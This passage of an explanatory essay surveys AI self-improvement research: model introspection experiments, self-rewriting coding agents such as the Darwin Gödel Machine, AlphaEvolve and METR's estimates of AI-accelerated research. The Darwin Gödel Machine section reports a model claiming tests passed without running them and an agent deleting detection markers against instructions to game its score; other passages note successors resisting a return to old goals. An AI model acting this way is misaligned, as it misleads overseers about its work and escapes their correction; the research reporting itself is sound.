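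But a successor would only need to be readable in part. A model could move its facts into a table, replace its arithmetic with a calculator and leave the rest of the network as it is. It could then improve the table and the calculator with ordinary programming. It could also work on the program that trains it, which people and language models can already read.

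## Language models reporting on their own workings

The tools for examining a network from outside are slow and leave most of its computation unexplained. Asking the model would be much quicker. If a language model had introspection, meaning access to its internal states that doesn't come only from watching its own behaviour, it might be able to report why it fails at something and which part of the network needs changing.

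People's reports on their own thinking give little reassurance that language models can report accurately on theirs. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises them, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the real causes. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

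### How a model explained its addition

Language models make similar mistakes when describing their own workings. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

An attribution graph of the calculation showed a different method. Some features estimated that the sum was near 92, while others looked up that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together these results gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

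The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training reinforced any features that produced correct sums, but the model learned its explanations from text written by people, who do carry the 1. An engineer who believed the model's account might try to improve its arithmetic by looking for a carrying step, but the graph showed no sign of one.

### Predicting its own answers

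Even a correct self-report may not come from introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later tests indicated that it had relied on clues in the sentence, which any reader could have used. A self-report shows introspection only if an outsider with the same information couldn't have worked out the answer.

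Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by having two models predict the behaviour of one:

1. They trained the model Llama 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u".
2. They trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour.
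3. They tested both models on new sets of tasks, without letting either write out any reasoning first.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6%. More examples didn't close the first gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

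The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it hadn't just memorised how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models work out their answer internally and then read off the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed with longer answers. For example, they couldn't predict how long a response would be or what they would name the main character in a story.

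*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in their training data or in the patterns they learn most easily. It also compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

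A model trying to improve itself would benefit most from knowing its weaknesses. One common weakness is abandoning an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted when it would do this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior at least as well, with 76.5% accuracy.

### Detecting an injected concept

Another way to test introspection is to alter a model's internal activity and see whether the model can detect the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activity as it prepared to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added these numbers to its activity on some trials, and asked whether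 it noticed anything.

With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own text. In one failure, the model began to deny noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the sentence, and only then changed its answer.

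Lindsey also ruled out the simpler explanation that injections make the model say "yes" to everything, because the injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

In another experiment, he forced the model to reply with the word "bread" where it made no sense. When he asked about this, the model called it an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The claim that the word was intentional was still false, because the model hadn't chosen it.

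Other researchers have found similar abilities in models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in most detail. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two larger models with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Their rates below are for the best layer and exclude incoherent answers, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

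| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least about 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

In Gemma, some features respond to the disturbance soon after the injection. They suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". This circuit is missing from the base model, which has learned only to predict text. It appears during the further training that turns the base model into an assistant.

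The last row suggests that the same training also hides some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. Adding one trained list of numbers to the model brought out more of the ability, raising detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no increase in false alarms.

### What the models are detecting

Detecting an injected concept is much less useful if the model can't identify it. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then make up a plausible answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people making up reasons for their choices.

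Some of Qwen's reports may not reflect detection of the injections. Even in one of the settings with the strongest evidence, injections led it, on 29% of trials, to report that it felt as though it had hands.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports more optimistic results. A model's internal signals carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected into it. Identifying the concept perfectly takes log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the signals carried at most about half the information needed. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it more likely to come up whether or not the model recognises the injection.

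The models may not be detecting injections specifically either. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. A general sense that something is odd would be enough to explain these results. The researchers don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model the difference.

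Some disturbances are also very easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the sentence from the model's internal activity.

Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model was given none. Still, the result means that a model can locate a disturbance without being able to inspect anything as complicated as its method of addition.

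In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated a year of injection experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are commercial models, and only the companies that own them can inspect their internal activity.

One of those companies, Anthropic, reported in 2026 that a small set of Claude's internal patterns, each linked to a word, has a special role. The company compares them to the part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. If this is right, a model's reports could be accurate about these patterns and still be wrong about most of its processing, perhaps including how it adds.

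The two most capable models did best in Lindsey's experiments, which is the opposite of what the moving-target objection predicts, but he found no clear trend among the others. Noticing an injected word is also much less than understanding how one's own mind works.

### The introspection threshold

The introspection threshold that Zhang and colleagues propose for sustained self-improvement is far more demanding. To cross it, a system would have to simulate its own operation and use the results to decide what to change. They build a program that does so from three parts:

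- a simulator, *S*, which runs a program for at most *T* steps and records what happens;
- an evaluator, *V*, which scores the record;
- a modifier, *M*, which uses the score to write a changed version of the program.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program ω that can apply all three to its own code. Its output is the code of its successor:

ω′ = M(V(S(ω)))

The successor can then do the same. The limit of *T* steps keeps the self-simulation from running for ever.

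The paper's main text describes ω with a different equation, under which ω and its rewritten version give the same outputs. That would rule out every improvement except in speed or memory use. The definition given here comes from the appendix and avoids this problem.

Zhang and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can eventually turn themselves into any program. The proof uses a modifier that steps through every possible text and an evaluator that accepts everything, so it shows what such a program can become, not whether it improves. The possible results include every bad program, as well as versions of the original with its safety rules removed.

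If the modifier searches for proofs that a change helps, and the evaluator accepts only such proofs, the program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine. Its rewrites have the same guarantee of being optimal, but the proofs are just as hard to find.

Another theorem supports the claim that introspection is necessary. It applies to a finite program that:

- receives none of its own code from outside;
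- works out its own changes;
- can write anything in any part of itself, leave the rest as it was, and still have this ability afterwards.

To produce an unchanged successor, a program has to write out all of its own code, so it must be able to describe itself completely. It can't contain a literal copy of itself, so it must rebuild the description from a shorter one, as a quine does.

None of these theorems is about language models. Zhang and colleagues judge from experiments like those above that current models have only "quasi-introspection". They find that models have some information about their own abilities, but predict their own behaviour weakly, detect their own errors unreliably and change themselves only superficially. They suggest three possible causes: models can't read all their own weights while running, each pass through their layers allows only limited computation, and their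 descriptions of themselves may just repeat patterns in human writing.

### Whether a self-improver needs introspection

The theorem's conditions are far stricter than self-improvement requires. A program that can rewrite only its sorting routine doesn't meet them, because it can't change every part of itself, but it can still make itself faster. A program that opens the file containing its own code doesn't meet them either, yet it can edit the file.

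Zhang and colleagues accept that a system which receives its own code from outside doesn't need to contain a description of itself, but they argue that its self-modification isn't autonomous because it depends on outside help. That is a reasonable use of "autonomous", but it changes the claim. A surgeon who relies on a scanner also has help, which is no reason to expect the operation to fail. Likewise, a model that relies on a file of its weights could keep improving as long as it has the file.

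The paper explains that random changes can give von Neumann's self-reproducing machine new abilities. Yet it also sets aside systems that change at random, classing them with his machines below the critical size.

The evidence that current systems stall suggests that they have trouble checking their own answers. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Other research found that models often can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Better introspection might not help much, because even a perfect self-simulation would only predict the model's answer, without showing whether it was right.

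The claim that self-improvement requires introspection is well supported only for a system that has to do everything internally. Other systems can read a description of themselves in a file and use a test to evaluate each change.

### Studying a copy

A model with access to its own weights could also load a copy of itself and study it as a scientist would. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in some situation can run it, which is how they found the correct answers to their questions. Even after Llama was trained to predict its own behavior, its predictions were right less than half the time, while running a copy with the same settings gives the answer directly.

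A copy would also help the model find out how it reached an answer. Singh and colleagues note that every internal computation of a language model is observable, whereas psychologists have to infer what happens in a person's mind from behaviour. If the model runs the copy on a text it read yesterday, the copy's activity will match its own from that reading, apart from small numerical differences like those Rubin and colleagues saw in some of their reruns. The model could then trace the copy's calculation, inject concepts into it or train a probe on it. Rubin's probe could read the partly trained OLMo model almost perfectly when the model's own answers were no better than guesses.

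A model that studies a copy of itself avoids the regress, because the copy doesn't have to contain the investigation or any notes about it. The copy also doesn't change while the model examines it, and the model can make a new one after each improvement. Each new copy may still be harder to understand than the last if it is more complex.

The model would still be limited by current tools for reading networks, and it would share the copy's blind spots. If it wrongly believes that a certain dose of a drug is safe, it will mark the copy's dangerous answer as correct. Models may also rate their copies' answers too highly. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models can recognise their own writing, and the better they are at this, the more they favour it. Like the emulated woman, the model would therefore need a check that didn't depend on its own opinion.

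Introspection could still save time. Suppose a model has to find its weaknesses among 100 tasks that each take ten hours. Running copies of the model on all of them would take 1,000 hours of computing. If the model could reliably pick out the 20 tasks it was most likely to fail, running only those would take 200 hours. But the models that Binder and colleagues trained were worst at predicting their longer answers, where a good prediction would save the most work.

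## Coding agents that rewrite themselves by trial and selection

A model that finds a weakness in a copy of itself may still not know how to fix it, but it can try a change and test the result. Natural selection produced human brains, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, produced language models. Both processes produced capable minds without understanding anything, which counts against premise 1 of the moving-target objection, that an improver must understand what it improves.

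Natural selection needs variation that offspring inherit, a measure of success (how many descendants an organism leaves) and a great many generations. Gradient descent can work without random variation, using only many small steps and a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)<sup>2</sup>. When *w* is 1, the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so raising *w* will lower the error. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from *w* raises it to 1.4 and lowers the error to 2.56. More steps bring *w* close to 3. The calculation is the same whatever *w* does in the network.

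Gradient descent makes small numerical changes, so it doesn't work directly on program code. Software that rewrites its own code has to rely on variation and selection instead. Random edits nearly always break a program, but language models have learned enough about code to suggest sensible ones. EURISKO seems to have stalled because it lacked this kind of knowledge.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

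A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that rewrite this code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that a change will help, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) needs only test results.

The first agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite all of it. The system stores its agents in an archive, and each round goes as follows:

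1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

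The choice of parent favours agents that have high scores and few working children. If an agent's score is α (between 0 and 1) and it has *n* children that can edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. An agent that scores 40% and has no such children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

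The language model's weights, the tests and the rules for running the archive all stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the program that trains their model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Luck probably explains some of the difference, since the top scorer on a small test has often done unusually well by chance.

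The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full 30-point gain didn't depend on agents becoming better at improving agents. The other 11 points are evidence of recursive self-improvement. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. This evidence is limited because the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the run in which the first agent made every change cost about $10,000.

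Without an archive, one bad change became the starting point for everything that followed. The archive also let the system build on agents that scored lower than their parents. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, such an agent later had descendants that beat every earlier agent.

### What the agents changed

One successful change let the editing tool replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Others let the agent view selected lines, make several attempts at a task and ask a model to pick the best one.

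Some of these improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent's code scored 59.5%. The code from the Polyglot run raised the same model's score on Polyglot only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

A programmer could have thought of any of these changes, but o1 had to understand the code fairly well to suggest them, so the DGM's improvement did depend on some understanding. But nobody had to understand the language model's weights or know in advance which suggestions would work. About half of the children could no longer edit code, and the tests filtered them out. Premise 1 is much more plausible as a claim about finding good suggestions than as a claim that an improver must understand the whole mind.

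### An agent that gamed its score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any of them. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a solution.

To catch fake tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was only imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two changes without solving the problem. It had removed the markers, against instructions, so the scoring program had nothing to detect. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, and its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting fake tool use from the output.

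This resembles EURISKO's H59, which took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and cheating was more common when they left it visible. Hiding it didn't prevent cheating, though, because the agents could still change the records the program depended on.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that is good at solving tasks isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the scores the DGM uses to choose parent agents to the best results of those agents' descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285, where 1 would be perfect.

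Their own system judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. It estimates a clade's worth as

tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 8 of 20 each. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 28 of 60, or 47%. Agent B passes only 9 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 14, so its clade has passed 60%. The DGM's formula would favour A, because A's own score is higher and both agents have two children, while the Huxley Gödel Machine would favour B. The Huxley Gödel Machine chooses partly at random, so agents with few results still get a chance.

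This estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with later success, even though the researchers excluded the branch containing the best descendant to keep the comparison fair. The effect on final scores was smaller. Both systems started at 40%, and the Huxley system reached 56.7% while the DGM reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing was clearer, with the Huxley system using 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231.

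A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%, but the search had used those same tasks. On tasks the agent had never seen, which are a fairer test, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent.

Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's worth could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that proofs use no resources. In practice, the system has only the track record of existing descendants. That is enough to show that some agents are better at self-improvement than others, even without an explanation of why.

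### Letting the evaluator improve

A fixed test stops being useful once all the good agents score about the same on it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too.

For coding, the system keeps the usual tests and adds an AI reviewer that grades each agent's work. It divides the search into periods called epochs:

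1. During an epoch, one reviewer grades every agent and doesn't change.
2. The system meanwhile breeds rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of examples, such as code changes that have already been accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over if it beats the current reviewer on those examples.
4. The system then deletes every grade that depended on the old reviewer, since the two reviewers may have different standards.

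The fixed examples limit how far the standard can drift. If each reviewer's measured accuracy on these examples is within 3 percentage points of the true value, a new reviewer can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one.

The researchers tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They compared their method with a version of the Huxley search with fixed evaluators. Both versions could also rewrite the part of the system that makes the changes. This idea came from an earlier system, HyperAgents, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent shares it.

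With the model set to low reasoning effort, the Red Queen agent passed 82.1% of tasks it hadn't seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator agent and 68.8% for the model in a simple standard agent. The advantage on Polyglot was smaller (71.7% against 69.9%), but the search there also used less compute.

Other recent systems skip the long search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

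### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

The agents above improve the code around a language model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that has also improved the training of the model itself. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones.

One discovery it made using Gemini was a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that is performed constantly in Gemini's training. This made the routine 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

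AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the models it runs on, but cut training time by only 1%. It made one routine 23% faster, which reduced that routine's running time by about 19%. The routine can therefore have accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. If every round of AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds.

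Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has become a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), work that had previously taken people months.

People still have to provide the evaluator, the program that scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies it along with the instructions and the starting code. Preparing these can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design better probes for reading a model's internal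 activity. It closed about half the gap between a basic probe and the best possible one, but the researchers typically had to work out why results on new data lagged behind the score it was optimising.

### Whether a weaker judge can evaluate a smarter mind

A defender of the moving-target objection can accept all these results and still argue, more narrowly, that the evaluator may face a moving target. Trial and selection need an evaluator that can tell better from worse, and a smarter system's work may be harder to judge. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes the computer scientist Zitong Yang as saying that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification."

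When answers can be checked, checking them gets little harder as the agent improves. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A better mathematician could factor a much longer number, and the answer would still be easy to check. A clock can measure how fast a program runs no matter how clever its design is. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs "counterintuitive", but engineers can use designs they would never have thought of because the circuits have to pass formal checks that they still compute correctly.

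The fallback claim is much stronger in areas without such checks. No test can establish that a scientific paper is good, so Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge papers by AI writers. Two of the writers came from searches with fixed and evolving evaluators:

| AI reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from the best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 5% |
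| HyperAgents | 12% | 40% |
| Huxley, fixed evaluator | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen | 10% | 31% |

All four reviewers preferred the Red Queen writer, including the three from outside its system, which is some evidence of real improvement. But the reviewers accepted from 5% to 86% of the same writer's papers, so they disagree about what counts as good enough. They may also share biases that wouldn't show up in a vote among them.

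The researchers found one such bias in the Huxley reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. They corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, until the system found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. However, equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written and human papers are equally good.

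Many important tasks fall between these extremes, because real-world tests eventually show whether a solution works. A clinical trial, for example, can show whether a new drug helps patients. But if each test took three years, the DGM's 80 rounds would take 240 years when run one after another. Understanding is more valuable when tests are slow, because an improver that gets few trials has to choose them well.

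The judge may also improve along with the agent. In the Red Queen system's DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and the reviewer shared, as did 90% on Polyglot, so a single change could improve both. This is an important reply to the fallback claim, but shared code can also give both the same blind spots, which the fixed examples can't fully rule out. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that fixed examples limit the evaluation to what those examples can measure. A reviewer that agrees with human decisions about ordinary papers may still fail on a paper that is beyond the people who made those decisions.

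The fallback claim is therefore a serious objection to unlimited self-improvement in areas such as writing, strategy and ethics, but a weak one in mathematics and much of programming. It also has little to do with self-understanding, since a person judging a much smarter stranger has the same problem.

### Whether the loops soon level off

In their paper on the introspection threshold, Zhang and colleagues argue that most self-improvement loops soon level off, and that even the DGM depends on outside benchmarks to keep improving. They also describe how loops can get worse through model collapse, in which models train on text from earlier models and gradually lose variety. If an expression appears once in every thousand texts and a model learns only from a sample of a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the expression. Later models trained only on that model's output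 may then never recover it. Selecting the best outputs with an independent check can help, but the loop then depends on the check.

The newest results support part of this argument. In the DeepSWE experiment, the search with fixed evaluators stopped finding better coders, while the Red Queen search kept finding them. The fixed evaluators therefore partly caused the levelling off, and a better evaluator postponed it.

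Longer searches still brought diminishing returns. The Red Queen system's paper writer reached an average acceptance rate of 38.8% after a search that used about 45 million tokens (the units of text that models process, with output counted more heavily). Using five times as many tokens raised the rate only to 40.5%. In a similar experiment on mathematical proofs, the longer search produced the system's best prover, which scored an average of 4.33 out of 7. A prover designed by people scored 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error, and wrote more proofs that earned full marks.

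None of these systems slowed down for the reason the moving-target objection predicts, which is that its agents became too complicated for it to modify. Iacob and colleagues attribute the stall in their fixed-evaluator searches to a test that could no longer separate the best candidates. The unchanging language model is another likely limit. GPT-5 mini scored 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified before the Huxley search changed anything, slightly more than the DGM achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 80 rounds. The two experiments used different numbers of tasks and may have started from different code, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that replacing the model can raise scores as much as a long search for better code around it.

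## AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies regularly replace the language models that such agents run on, and the current model increasingly helps build the next one. Anthropic has said this about its Claude models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). For example, researchers might choose a question, have AI agents write the code and run experiments on small models, and use the results to plan the next large training run.

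### What the builders understand

The people and AI systems that build a model can read its training program, inspect its data and measure how fast its chips run. They also know roughly how results change with scale. Suppose a small model has an error of 2, and the error falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing power. Before paying to train a model with a thousand times as much computing power, the builders can predict that its error will be about 1.46.

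Small experiments also show which new methods are worthwhile. Using a method that reaches the same error with half the computing power is as good as doubling the number of chips. Anthropic has sometimes called such methods "compute multipliers", as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The builders don't know before training what the model's weights will be, and afterward they can explain only a small part of what the weights do. They understand the process of making the model much better than they understand the model itself. Similarly, brewers improved beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

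A model with ten times as many weights can come from almost the same training program. Training has become more elaborate over the years, but people can still read the program and divide it among teams. This is a problem for premise 2 of the moving-target objection, which says that the understanding an improver needs grows with the mind's complexity.

### Building a successor instead of editing oneself

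In a 2015 note, *Self-improvement without self-modification*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an AI can improve itself without changing its own code. It can build another AI and hand over its resources, or it can stay as it is and improve the process around it. Armstrong meant this as a warning that forbidding an AI to modify itself wouldn't stop it from improving.

The note also shows how an AI can avoid choosing each change itself, which the woman with the surgical device had to do. An AI that trains a successor chooses a design, some data and a training method, and the training program then sets every weight. The successor's design may be so different that knowing the older AI's weights would not help. The older AI also stays intact, so it can compare itself with the successor and discard a failure. The drawback is that a large training run takes far more time and money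 than editing a few lines of code.

Self-modification and AI systems designing AI require different knowledge, so the distinction between them matters to the moving-target objection, which is about what an improver has to know. One commenter on Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* sees no meaningful distinction between the two, which is reasonable as a view of the outcome, because both can produce a loop of improvement.

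AI Alignment Forum contributor petersalib points out that whether an AI builds a successor or edits itself, the resulting AI may not have the original's goals. It would then want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't agree to return to the old ones. A training team has no measure of a model's goals as precise as its measure of the model's error.

### Measured progress on research tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first do most of the tasks to show how long each takes a person. METR then estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled professional about two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

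Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR tested could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

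Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

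The largest uncertainty is how well the tests represent real research. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so a model expected to manage a 33-hour task would manage only a one-hour task in OpenAI's daily work.

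### How much faster research has become

METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up research inside a laboratory. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

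- On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4.
- METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.
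- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Only the first two are measurements. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

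Anthropic itself had reached a similar figure. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much:

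1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
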